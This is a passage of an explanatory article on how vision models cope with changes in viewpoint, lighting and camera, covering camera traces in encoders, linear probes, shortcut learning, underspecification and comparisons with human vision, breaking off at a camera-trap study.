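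Unlike these models, the largest general-purpose systems can reason about an image in text before answering. In the September 2026 study by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1 on finding objects and drawing boxes around them, compared with 78.4 for a specialised detector. The other five systems scored between 31.1 and 87.0. Astra scored 86.1 on telling apart very similar things, compared with 96.5 for people, and 80.8 on questions about driving scenes, compared with 88.1 for people.

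We can't tell from these scores whether models lose less performance under new viewing conditions than they did in 2021. The researchers chose benchmarks on which current systems still had room to improve, so a gap between Astra and people is partly a result of that choice. They didn't include ObjectNet, ImageNet-C or ImageNet-ES, which would have allowed a comparison with earlier models.

The study includes dim light only as a task in restoring damaged images. All the systems did badly at restoration, scoring between 17.2 and 17.7 decibels, compared with 30.7 for a specialised program. A 13-decibel difference means about 20 times the mean squared error per pixel. In one dark picture of a bowling alley, Astra and the image generator it worked with turned four pins into five.

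A system that can't restore a dark photograph exactly may still recognise the bowling pins in it, because naming an object requires much less detail than reconstructing every pixel. The driving scenes and the puzzles with several views vary in angle and lighting, but each score averages over that variation. The study therefore doesn't show how much accuracy any of the six systems would lose if only the viewpoint, exposure or camera changed.

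## Do models use traces of the camera to recognise objects?

Changing the camera can affect a model's answer even when the object is just as easy to see. People often photograph birds with a long lens and food with a phone. If each kind of camera leaves a recognisable trace in the pixels, a model trained on these photographs can use that trace as a hint about the subject. The hint becomes misleading when someone photographs a bird with a phone.

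### Marks in the pixels

Investigators use such traces to find out which camera took a photograph. *Beyond PRNU* (Manisha, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes several. Each camera model's lens distorts the picture in its own way. Each detector measures only one of three colours, and manufacturers use different methods to estimate the other two, each of which makes neighbouring pixels depend on one another in a characteristic way. White balance and JPEG compression also leave statistical traces. Many cameras correct lens distortion in software, which adds another trace because the software calculates new pixel values from neighbouring ones (*Landscape More Secure Than Portrait*, 2024).

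The sensor's mark differs even between two cameras of the same model, because manufacturing makes some detectors slightly more sensitive to light than others. Suppose a detector reads 1% too high and records 101 instead of 100. Random noise of about 3 units hides this error in a single picture. *PRNU-Bench* (Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu, 2025) describes how to recover the pattern by removing the noise from each photograph, subtracting the cleaned picture from the original and averaging the differences over many photographs. With 50 photographs, the random part shrinks to 3/√50, or about 0.4 units, while the detector's error stays at 1.

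Shrinking a picture to the size that vision networks use destroys most of this fine sensor pattern. To test whether any other trace of the camera survives, Manisha and colleagues shrank photographs to 224 × 224 pixels, confirmed that the sensor pattern was no longer detectable, and trained a ResNet on them. The network could still help to tell apart individual cameras of the same model.

Networks can also learn to use camera marks without being trained to. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict the relative position of two small pieces of a photograph, hoping that it would learn to recognise objects and their parts. For some photographs, the network instead used coloured fringes, which appear because lenses focus each colour slightly differently and which vary with distance from the centre of the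 picture. They trained another network to predict each piece's position directly. On the 10% of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the differences between green and magenta raised the error to 0.321.

### Reading the camera from a representation

A linear probe tests whether an encoder's representation contains a given piece of information, such as the camera's maker. Researchers freeze the encoder, so its weights no longer change, and run it on many photographs whose maker they know. For each photograph they get a list of numbers z. They then train a simple classifier that gives each maker k the score

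s_k = w_k · z + b_k

and picks the maker with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights w_k and the constants b_k. The probe can do little more than add up the encoder's numbers, so if it beats guessing on new photographs, the information must already be in the representation in an easily readable form.

Ryan Ramos, Vladan Stojnić and colleagues tested 47 encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025). Twenty-four learned by matching images with captions, as CLIP does, and 11 learned from ImageNet's labels. The other 12, including DINOv2, are self-supervised, which means they learned without labels or captions, mainly by matching altered copies of the same picture.

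The team recompressed each ImageNet photograph with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random, and trained probes to identify the setting. The settings combined three fairly high quality levels with two ways of storing colour. Probes on the best caption-trained encoders were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

Camera attributes are harder to test because they correlate with what is photographed. People raise the ISO at night, so a probe could predict the ISO by recognising a night scene. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with recorded settings, took at most ten per photographer per month, and used different photographers for training and testing the probes. They also covered the central 95% of each picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, this leaves a border about three pixels wide, too little for the encoders to recognise objects.

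The probes still predicted camera attributes better than chance. Guessing among nine manufacturers would be right 11.1% of the time, but all the caption-trained encoders exceeded 20%, and some exceeded 30%. The mask probably doesn't remove every clue about the scene. Even a thin frame shows whether a picture is dark, which could help a probe predict the ISO or exposure time. But brightness seems less likely to explain how the probes recognised the manufacturer.

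In the conference version of the study, the researchers masked 90% of each picture, and probes on self-supervised encoders did much worse at predicting camera attributes than probes on most caption-trained encoders. For the revised version, they resized and cropped the pictures identically for every encoder before masking them. The gap narrowed, and self-supervised encoders gave the best results on some attributes, so differences in preparation probably caused part of the original gap.

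### One scene, two cameras

A successful probe doesn't prove that the camera affects what a model recognises. A representation consists of hundreds of numbers, and a few of them could reveal the camera while hardly changing which pictures the encoder treats as similar. To find out whether the camera interferes with recognition, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, with a modern smartphone and with an older digital camera. They then ran a search test in four steps:

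1. Take one photograph, such as a smartphone picture of a bicycle, as the query.
2. Put the older camera's picture of the same bicycle into a collection, as the target.
3. Fill the rest of the collection with pictures of other scenes. In the same-camera test, these come from smartphones, like the query. In the different-camera test, they come from older cameras, like the target.
4. Rank the collection by similarity to the query and check whether the target comes first.

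Both tests use the same queries and targets, and differ only in the type of camera that took the competing pictures. An encoder unaffected by the camera type would therefore find the target equally often in both. But the encoders did worse when the competing pictures came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder that found nearly every target in the different-camera test found fewer than 85% in the same-camera test.

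Suppose the bicycle's two pictures have a similarity of 0.80, a picture of another bicycle has a similarity of 0.75 to the query, and sharing a camera type with the query adds 0.10. In the different-camera test, neither picture gains the extra 0.10, so the target ranks first. In the same-camera test, the wrong bicycle scores 0.85 and ranks above the target, which stays at 0.80. The encoder represents the bicycles well enough to tell them apart, but the shared camera type changes their ranking.

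The old and new cameras may differ in ways that people notice, such as colour or sharpness, so this test doesn't isolate invisible traces. The team's experiment with JPEG settings isolates them better. The team classified each test picture by a vote among the most similar labelled pictures. For sensitive encoders, accuracy changed considerably depending on whether pictures from the right category or from the wrong ones had the same JPEG setting as the test picture. Sharpening and resizing had smaller effects, and the method of calculating new pixels during resizing mostly had no effect.

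When all the labelled pictures had one setting and the test picture had another, accuracy was only slightly lower than when all the settings matched. This makes sense because the mismatch makes the test picture less similar to right and wrong candidates alike. Robustness tests usually apply the same change to every test image, so they can miss a strong dependence on the camera.

The classifier in this experiment had no way to discount the compression. A trained last layer could learn to give less weight to the features that encode it, unless the training images made those features useful. The voting results may therefore overstate how much compression affects a classifier with a trained last layer.

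### Which encoders are most sensitive?

Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive in both experiments, and self-supervised encoders were among the least sensitive. Some encoders trained on labels also reacted strongly, especially ConvNeXts, a newer family of convolutional networks. But the types overlap in sensitivity. Using ordinary, unmasked Flickr photographs, Ramos and colleagues counted how many of a picture's ten nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera, smartphone or not. The share was 70% for one version of CLIP, but 59% for a version of SigLIP, which is also caption-trained, and 58% for MoCo v3, a self-supervised encoder.

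The researchers suspect that the difference comes from how images are altered during training. Self-supervised training often randomly changes colours, converts pictures to greyscale or blurs them, while CLIP's training does much less of this. An encoder that has to match a sharp picture with a blurred copy can't rely on fine pixel patterns. To test the idea, the team trained a CLIP-type model on 15 million photographs with and without such alterations. The alterations greatly reduced the traces of processing and, less consistently, those of the camera. But they can't be the whole explanation, because some SigLIP models retain little information about JPEG settings despite training without heavy alterations.

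### How cameras and subjects go together

Alterations may explain why some encoders lose the traces, but not why an encoder would learn them. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that camera traces help models predict labels and captions because certain subjects appear more often with certain settings. They measured this association with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible).

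To calculate V, count how many images have each combination of subject and setting. Then work out how many would have it if subject and setting were unrelated, and compute

χ² = sum of (actual count − expected count)² / expected count,

V = √( χ² / (n(m − 1)) ),

where n is the number of images and m is the number of subjects or of settings, whichever is smaller. For example, suppose 60 of 100 football pictures and 40 of 100 kitchen pictures come from a long lens. Without any association, we would expect 50 of each. Each of the four combinations is off by 10, so χ² = 4 × 100/50 = 8 and V = √(8/200) = 0.2. If the counts were 90 and 10, V would be 0.8.

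The association between JPEG settings and image categories (Cramér's V) was 0.047 in ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Chance produces some association when there are many categories. With k categories, fewer than k settings and n images, V would be about √((k − 1)/n) even if settings and categories were unrelated, or about 0.03 for ImageNet and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k. If the published values include this chance association, removing it would leave roughly 0.04 and 0.05, so the association is weak but probably real.

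Models trained on ImageNet-21k were also more sensitive to camera traces than models of the same four types trained on ImageNet. This fits the explanation, but ImageNet-21k differs from ImageNet in many other ways. Stojnić and colleagues therefore created associations of known strength.

### Tying JPEG settings to categories

They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one at random to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They then recompressed every training image, using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. V was roughly equal to p. Even when p is 1, the setting alone can't identify an image's category, because about 45 categories share each setting.

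The team trained a separate ResNet-50 for each value of p and tested it on two versions of the validation images. In the first, JPEG settings were tied to categories as they were in training, and accuracy rose as the association grew stronger. The second was the ordinary validation set, where the association didn't help. Accuracy there hardly changed when the training association was weak but fell clearly when it was strong. Researchers with only the first version would have concluded that the network was getting better at recognising objects.

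Probes found almost no trace of the JPEG setting when p was zero, and a stronger trace as p rose. As p rose, the networks also retained more information about resizing, the camera's maker and the aperture, even though these had not been linked to the categories. Learning to use one faint pixel pattern apparently makes a network more sensitive to others.

Probes on successive layers suggest how this happens. In all the networks, the early layers contained much information about the JPEG setting. This information declined in the deeper layers of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept increasing in one trained with a strong association between JPEG setting and category, presumably because the trace helped to predict the category.

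These results matter for any benchmark that shares cameras and processing with the training data. ImageNet's training and validation photographs come from the same kinds of web search, so they probably share many associations between cameras and subjects, and a model can raise its score by using them. ImageNetV2 repeated the same procedure and probably has similar associations. In pictures from a single ceiling-mounted camera, every object carries much the same trace, so the trace doesn't help to tell objects apart. A model that relies on it may favour categories that its training set associates with similar cameras.

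To expose a model that recognises objects by traces of the camera, a test set has to break the link between camera and category, for example by including pictures of every category from the same cameras. Croitoru and colleagues faced the reverse problem when testing programs that identify cameras. If one camera's pictures come from a holiday in Rome and another's from an office in New York, a program can identify the camera by the scene. They therefore photographed the same office with every camera, using one side of the room for reference pictures and the other for the test.

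### Camera settings in LAION

Researchers can easily assign JPEG settings to an image, but they can't change the camera settings used to take it. To study camera settings, Stojnić and colleagues used about 40 million images from a version of LAION that still had these settings recorded, and sorted the images' captions into 6,238 topics. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Exposure times differed between pictures of birds and kitchens, and apertures differed between pictures of weddings and eyewear.

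The team then selected three sets of 6.4 million images each, which differed in how strongly topic was associated with the combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure time and ISO. The first was a random sample, with a V of 0.255. For the second, they kept only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166. They trained CLIP-type models on each set.

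Models trained on the set with the stronger association were more easily distracted by the camera and less accurate at recognising ImageNet categories. Models trained on the set with the weaker association were the most accurate and tended to be less distracted. Probes gave less clear results. The selection also changed which images the models saw, so the difference in accuracy may not be entirely due to the association. Some camera settings have visible effects, such as a blurred background, so the models may have used more than invisible traces.

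### Reducing the effect

Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies on networks trained with ImageNet's natural associations. The first adds random colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion during training. The second, a linear correction, multiplies a trained encoder's representation by a matrix that starts as the identity. The researchers train a probe to recognise JPEG settings from the corrected representation, then adjust the matrix to make the probe's predictions as uncertain as possible while keeping the representation close to the original. They repeat these two steps ten times.

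The table gives the results for ResNet-50. The "JPEG effect" is the difference in accuracy between when an image shares its JPEG setting with the right category and when it shares it with the wrong ones. The "camera effect" is the difference between the two search tests with paired photographs.

| | Ordinary training | Altered training images | Linear correction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, JPEG setting (guessing: 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
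| Probe accuracy, camera maker (guessing: 11.1%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| JPEG effect, points | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Camera effect, points | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Both remedies reduced the interference, but the probes still did better than chance. The camera effects are less certain than the JPEG effects, because one percentage point is only about seven of the 730 pairs. Each remedy also lowered ImageNet accuracy by about one point. Part of that loss could be accuracy the network had gained from the traces, but blurring and greyscale also remove details and colours that help to recognise objects.

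The linear correction also made CLIP, SigLIP and other published encoders less sensitive to JPEG settings, other processing and the camera, without lowering their overall accuracy. The researchers had trained it only on JPEG settings. The correction often raised accuracy on ImageNet-C and on test sets of sketches and other artistic renditions, mostly for the encoders that had been most sensitive, but it sometimes lowered DINOv2's accuracy.

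Altering the training images raised ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, and on ImageNet-C from 44.2% to 45.0%. The gain on sketches is weak evidence about camera traces, because training on greyscale pictures may help a network recognise drawings without colour. Stojnić and colleagues did not measure how much either remedy would help with photos of ordinary objects taken with a new camera, and they leave open how much camera traces distort existing benchmarks.

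Training on generated images instead of photographs doesn't seem to solve the problem. When the team trained networks on Stable Diffusion images, all saved with the same JPEG setting, the networks were about as sensitive to processing as those trained on ImageNet. Stable Diffusion may have reproduced traces from the photographs in its training data. However, networks trained with a strong link between JPEG settings and categories were better at distinguishing generated images from real ones, so an encoder that ignores traces of the camera may be worse at detecting fakes.

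## What does accuracy show about a model's competence and representations?

Two networks can label the same photograph of a bird correctly, one by the bird's shape and the other partly by the trace of a long lens. Top-1 accuracy counts both answers alike. People nevertheless often treat a high score as evidence of competence, the underlying ability that a test is supposed to demonstrate, and expect that ability to carry over to new conditions. Their argument has three steps:

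1. On the benchmark, the model names objects about as accurately as people do.
2. The best explanation is that the model, like people, represents objects independently of viewpoint, lighting and camera.
3. The model will therefore recognise the same objects under other viewing conditions.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that 29 of the 38 teams in the last ImageNet competition matched or surpassed people's accuracy. But people and models can have the same average accuracy and fail on different pictures.

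Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models with 90 people picture by picture, using 85,120 answers that the people gave in a laboratory. The 17 test sets contained sketches, silhouettes and photographs altered by changes such as noise, blur, low contrast or rotation. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as chair or dog. The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets, although people might have done better with more time.

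People and models still failed on different images, and error consistency was much higher between people than between people and models. Most models made similar errors, whatever their design. High accuracy didn't guarantee human-like errors. Noisy Student was much more accurate than people but had low error consistency with them, while CLIP, trained on a similar number of images, had higher consistency with people.

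On the test sets of sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and pictures whose shape and texture conflict, more accurate models made errors more like people's. This was not true on the other 12 sets, which included low contrast, noise and rotated pictures, and where the best models were more accurate than people. The evidence is therefore mixed for changes that resemble viewing conditions.

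Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models make similar errors because they learn from similar images. If so, two copies of one network trained on different datasets should agree less than two different networks trained on the same dataset, and they found evidence of this.

All 52 models date from 2021 or earlier, but newer models also often failed on different pictures than people did in tests with rotated objects (2024) and LAION-C (2025). *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) reports that networks' strategies differ more from people's as the networks become larger and more accurate. This doesn't necessarily contradict the more human-like errors on sketches, because a person and a model can fail on the same picture for different reasons.

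GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest systems, came close to human performance on three-dimensional scenes and multiple views in 2026, but its average score doesn't show whether its errors were nearly the same as people's or very different.

Errors that differ from people's are evidence that a model doesn't recognise objects the way people do, but not that its representation depends on viewing conditions. A model could recognise teapots from every angle by a method that no person uses.

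### When a shortcut explains the score equally well

A high score suggests stable recognition only if other explanations fit the score less well. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy example to show how easily another explanation can fit. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers removed the link between shape and position, because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes.

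At least three rules solve the original task: looking at the shape, looking at the position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A standard test set can expose a network that has merely memorised its training images, but it can't distinguish these rules, because all three give the right answers. In terms of probability,

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | shape rule) / P(result | position rule).

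On pictures with the original arrangement, a network's results are about equally probable under the shape rule and the position rule. The ratio of the two probabilities is then about 1, so even thousands of correct answers don't make the shape rule more likely. Suppose a network gets nine of ten pictures with random positions right. If the shape rule is right 95% of the time on such pictures and the position rule 50%, the probabilities of this result are about 0.315 and 0.0098. The result therefore multiplies the odds of the shape rule over the position rule by about 32.

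Shortcuts in real datasets can be much harder to notice. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and predicted pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. Suppose 80% of one hospital's scans show pneumonia and only 10% of another's do. A program that recognises only the hospital could predict pneumonia for every scan from the first and none from the second. It would be right on 80% of the first hospital's scans and 90% of the second's, or 85% overall if each supplies half of the scans.

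A network's design affects which shortcuts it can learn. The network in the star example had a separate weight for every pixel position. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so it couldn't have used that shortcut. It can still use texture or background, though, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that such cues are systematically linked to the labels even in very large datasets.

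### Fifty networks with the same score

In the X-ray example, the shortcut raises the standard score, so training for accuracy favors it. Sometimes, though, a training procedure can produce many models with equally good standard scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls such a procedure underspecified. The models may behave differently under new conditions, and arbitrary choices determine which one a developer gets.

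To test this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and other random choices in training. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, by training it further on ImageNet with different seeds and starting values for the new weights. The table gives average top-1 accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The four corruptions come from ImageNet-C at its highest severity.

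| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 copies are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart. For ResNet-50, that gap is about half a point on ImageNet but 11 points on pixelated images. A developer who trained one copy could not tell from its ImageNet score whether it would do well or badly on pixelated images.

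On ObjectNet, the same calculation gives a difference of only about one point between the best and worst ResNet-50. All the copies lost about the same amount of accuracy, so random choices can't explain why ResNet-50 does so badly there. The cause is more likely something the copies share, such as the training photographs or the network's design.

Two copies of ResNet-50 still chose different labels for 50.9% of ObjectNet's pictures on average, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet's pictures from the same categories. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because models that are often wrong have more ways to disagree. But the copies also shared many errors. They gave the same label to 49.1% of ObjectNet's pictures and were right on only 25.9%, so they must have agreed on a wrong label for at least 23%.

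D'Amour and colleagues also report that a copy's ImageNet score barely predicted its rank on the corrupted images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copies' ImageNet scores differed by about as much as chance would produce among equally good copies, and such small differences can't predict much. The result is compatible with the linear trends that Taori and Miller found across models with very different scores.

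In another experiment, the team trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on these images than on the standard test set, by more than the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) would explain. Two of the copies predicted probabilities that matched the actual rate of disease about equally well for each of four familiar camera types, but one matched it clearly better than the other for the new type. The experiment covers only one new camera type, but it shows that networks that perform similarly on familiar cameras can perform differently on an unfamiliar one.

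### Scores for resemblance to human vision

Some researchers try to support the second step more directly, by measuring how closely a model's errors or internal activations match the errors or brain activity of people and monkeys. Brain-Score, for example, combines several such comparisons into one score. Bowers and colleagues argue that these scores have the same weakness as accuracy. The test images vary in many ways at once, so a model can predict people's behaviour or brain activity well while using different features from the ones people use.

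Representational similarity analysis, a common method, shows how this can happen. For every pair of images, researchers measure how far apart the two are in the model and in the brain, then correlate the two lists of distances. Suppose the images show two steel teapots and two yellow bananas. A system that represents only shape and one that represents only colour both group the teapots together and the bananas together, so their distances correlate perfectly. If the images instead show a steel teapot, a yellow teapot, a steel banana and a yellow banana, the first system groups them by shape and the second by colour. The correlation is then −0.5 if the distance is 0 within a group and 1 between groups.

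Averaging can also hide how results differ between conditions. In one experiment behind Brain-Score, researchers recorded monkeys' brain activity while varying the size, position and orientation of the objects shown. The data could be used to compare how monkeys and models handle changes in orientation, but Brain-Score combines all the images into a single result for each model. It also averages over the 17 test sets of Geirhos and colleagues, although more accurate models were more human-like on only some of these sets.

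Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one feature of the images at a time and check whether people and models react the same way. They conclude that current networks explain almost none of the findings of psychology and are not good models of human object recognition. In a commentary on their article, Linsley and Serre accept that networks often reach human accuracy by different strategies, but call for better training data and learning algorithms to fix this.

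The psychologist Chaz Firestone makes the opposite criticism, that Brain-Score can underrate similarity because it rarely allows for practical obstacles that keep one system from behaving like another. For example, a small child would probably get a low behavioural score despite having a human brain (Firestone, 2020, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*).

### Does a failure show that the ability is missing?

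Firestone applies the distinction Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics between competence (what a system knows) and performance (how it behaves when tested). An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies who drop their toys may know something about gravity but have poor control of their hands, since they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

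A better test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people and taught him sign language instead. He learned some signs but not the grammar. Because his voice was no longer an obstacle, this failure was stronger evidence that he couldn't learn grammar.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits so that they can be compared fairly with people. A tiny change to a photograph of a cat can make a network label it "dog" while people notice no difference. But the network receives the exact pixel values, while people see the picture through a screen and their eyes. When researchers put a simulated retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to make them mislabel the cat also made it look more like a dog to people.

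He also recommends giving people the same limits as machines. Networks trained on ImageNet can't describe an unfamiliar pattern as "black and white bars" and have to choose a label such as "crossword puzzle". In an experiment by Zhou and Firestone, people who had to choose from such labels agreed with the network more often than they would by chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalyses the experiment and disputes how much it shows, although agreement remained above chance in the new analysis. Beating chance is a modest result, because with two labels to choose from, people who agreed with the network on 60% of the pictures would beat chance but still disagree on 40%.

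Comparing people and machines fairly sometimes requires different test images for each. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment that cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. Accuracy just before and just after this point differed by 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer programs, and the experimenters concluded that human vision works differently. However, they had chosen the crops at the point where people's accuracy fell sharply. Firestone reports that a network's accuracy fell just as sharply when researchers chose the crops using the network's own results.

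Tests of viewing conditions face similar obstacles. Networks recognised many more of ObjectNet's objects after Borji cropped the images. Some models labelled SNAP's phones as iPods, but this error is weak evidence of how they handle light.

But if every failure could be blamed on the test, no result could count against a model's competence. Firestone therefore looks for differences between people and models that remain after researchers have removed the plausible obstacles. One of his examples is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. People could learn one such task from six examples, while the best convolutional network in a 2018 study was not significantly above chance after a million. The images were simple, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. This is good evidence against those networks' competence at the task, but it doesn't settle whether later kinds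 of model can do it.

One of his other examples is less convincing. Many networks label a picture of a cat with elephant skin an elephant, but label it a cat after training on images whose texture doesn't reveal the category. This shows that the same kind of network can learn to use shape, but the original network had different weights and may have lacked that competence. The distinction matters to a buyer because a model that already represents the object well may need only a tighter crop or a new last layer, while one that doesn't needs more training.

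### People also depend on the view

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", judging other systems against an inflated idea of human ability. The claim that people recognise objects independently of viewpoint overstates human ability if it means that the angle makes no difference. People named objects faster from views close to the canonical one, and rotation lowered their accuracy when they saw a picture only briefly.

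Psychologists disagree about how people recognise objects from different viewpoints. Irving Biederman proposed in 1987 that people recognise an object by its simple parts, such as cylinders and blocks, and how they fit together. Most such parts can be identified from many angles, so on this theory viewpoint should matter little as long as the same parts remain visible. Michael Tarr and others argued that people remember objects from particular views and match new images to them, which would make recognition slower and less accurate the more a view differs from the familiar ones.

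People name objects more slowly from unusual views, which fits Tarr's account but doesn't settle the dispute by itself. Unusual views often hide parts of the object, and Biederman's theory also predicts difficulty when parts are hidden. Under both accounts, people can name a teapot correctly from the side and from above. The accounts differ over the representation behind the answer, so a correct answer doesn't show whether that representation stays the same between the two views.

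### Three properties of a model

"Viewpoint-invariant" can mean that a model's output stays the same from every angle, so that it outputs "teapot" however the teapot is turned. It can also mean that the model's representation, the numbers it computes internally, doesn't change with the angle. Or it can mean that those numbers change in an orderly way that lets a simple rule find the category from any angle.

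DiCarlo and Cox (2007) argue in *Untangling invariant object recognition* that the brain represents objects in an orderly way that preserves the viewing angle. They describe each image as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. As a face turns, its point moves, and the points for all its possible images form a curved surface. In the early stages of vision, the surfaces of two faces are twisted around each other like two crumpled sheets of paper, and no flat plane can separate them. Later stages flatten and separate the surfaces but don't shrink them to single points, so information about the angle remains.

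Experiments on monkeys support this. A simple classifier could determine an object's category from about 200 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, even when the object's position and size changed. More complex classifiers did hardly any better. The simple classifiers failed on an equal number of simulated neurons from an early stage, so their success must have come mostly from the late representation. Individual neurons in the inferior temporal cortex are not fully invariant, which DiCarlo and Cox consider an advantage because the brain can then use the same representation to recognise an object and to estimate its pose, position and size.

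The table shows three invented encoders that represent each picture by two numbers.

| Picture | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot from the side | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Teapot from above | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Watering can from the side | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Watering can from above | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Models A and B classify a picture as a teapot if the first number is positive. Model C multiplies the two numbers and classifies the picture as a teapot if the product is positive. All three models classify all four pictures correctly, so their outputs are equally stable, but only A has an invariant representation. B represents the category in its first number and the viewpoint in its second. C's representation is neither invariant nor split into category and viewpoint in this way, because no straight line separates its teapots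 from its watering cans.

### Telling the three encoders apart

Accuracy is 100% for all three models, so it can't distinguish the encoders. An error wouldn't necessarily mean that a representation was worse, either. If the model with encoder B subtracted 1.5 times the second number from the first before checking the sign, it would classify the teapot seen from above as a watering can (1 − 1.5 = −0.5). The representation would be as good as before, and a new last layer would correct the error. For ResNet-152 on ObjectNet, by contrast, a retrained last layer recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

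Linear probes can reveal more of the differences. A category probe can get all four pictures right with A and B, but at most three with C. A viewpoint probe works with B and C but not with A. The pictures used to train the probe also affect the result. A category probe trained on the two side views and tested on the two views from above gets both right with A and B. It gets both wrong with C, because C's second number indicates the opposite category in views from above.

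As with the probes for camera makers, a successful probe for viewpoint doesn't show that the model uses that information. The viewpoint is easy to read from encoder B, but the model's rule doesn't use the second number.

Researchers can also measure distances between representations. The two views of the teapot are 0 apart in A, 1 in B and about 2.8 in C, while a teapot and a watering can seen from the same direction are 2 apart in all three. A search program that uses encoder C would match the teapot from above with the watering can from above, although the classifier names both correctly. But distances also depend on numbers that the classifier ignores. Multiplying B's second number by ten would put the two views of the teapot 10 apart without changing any of the classifier's answers.

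To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene by changing one thing and checking whether the answer changes. They can change the picture, as with the cat in elephant skin, or the representation. Setting the second number to zero changes none of the answers from the model with encoder B, but the model with encoder C can no longer tell teapots from watering cans. An intervention can mislead if it produces a picture or a set of numbers unlike anything the model normally processes, because the response may then reveal little about how the model handles ordinary images.

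A test of whether a network relies on shape does not show whether it can recognise that shape at any angle. The adversarially trained networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested relied on shape more than nearly all the others, which is closer to what people do, but turning the picture by 90 degrees lowered their accuracy by 50%.

Even encoder A's results support the third step only for the two viewpoints in the table. Its numbers might change completely for images taken from below the teapot, or from halfway between the side and the top. A network may fail even between familiar viewpoints. Madan and colleagues found misclassified views close to correctly classified ones, within the range of viewpoints on which they had trained their networks.

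## What happens when the camera changes in working systems?

Wildlife biologists, hospitals, carmakers and robot builders all use vision models with cameras other than the ones that took the training images. The camera rarely changes alone in these systems. A camera in a new valley also films different bushes, and a new clinic has different patients. To estimate how much of a drop in performance the camera caused, we need to know what else differed between images from the old and new cameras.

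### Wildlife cameras

Biologists leave camera traps in one place, where heat or movement triggers each picture. Nobody picks the angle of each shot or waits for good light, so these pictures don't reflect the photographers' habits that shaped ImageNet. Many show an animal at night, far away, behind a bush or partly outside the frame.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days. They tested it on the same cameras' pictures from odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine other cameras. The table gives top-1 accuracy (%) for pictures that contain an animal.

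| Input | Familiar sites | New sites | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 80.9 | 59.0 | 22.0 |
| Only the area around the animal | 91.9 | 80.4 | 11.4 |

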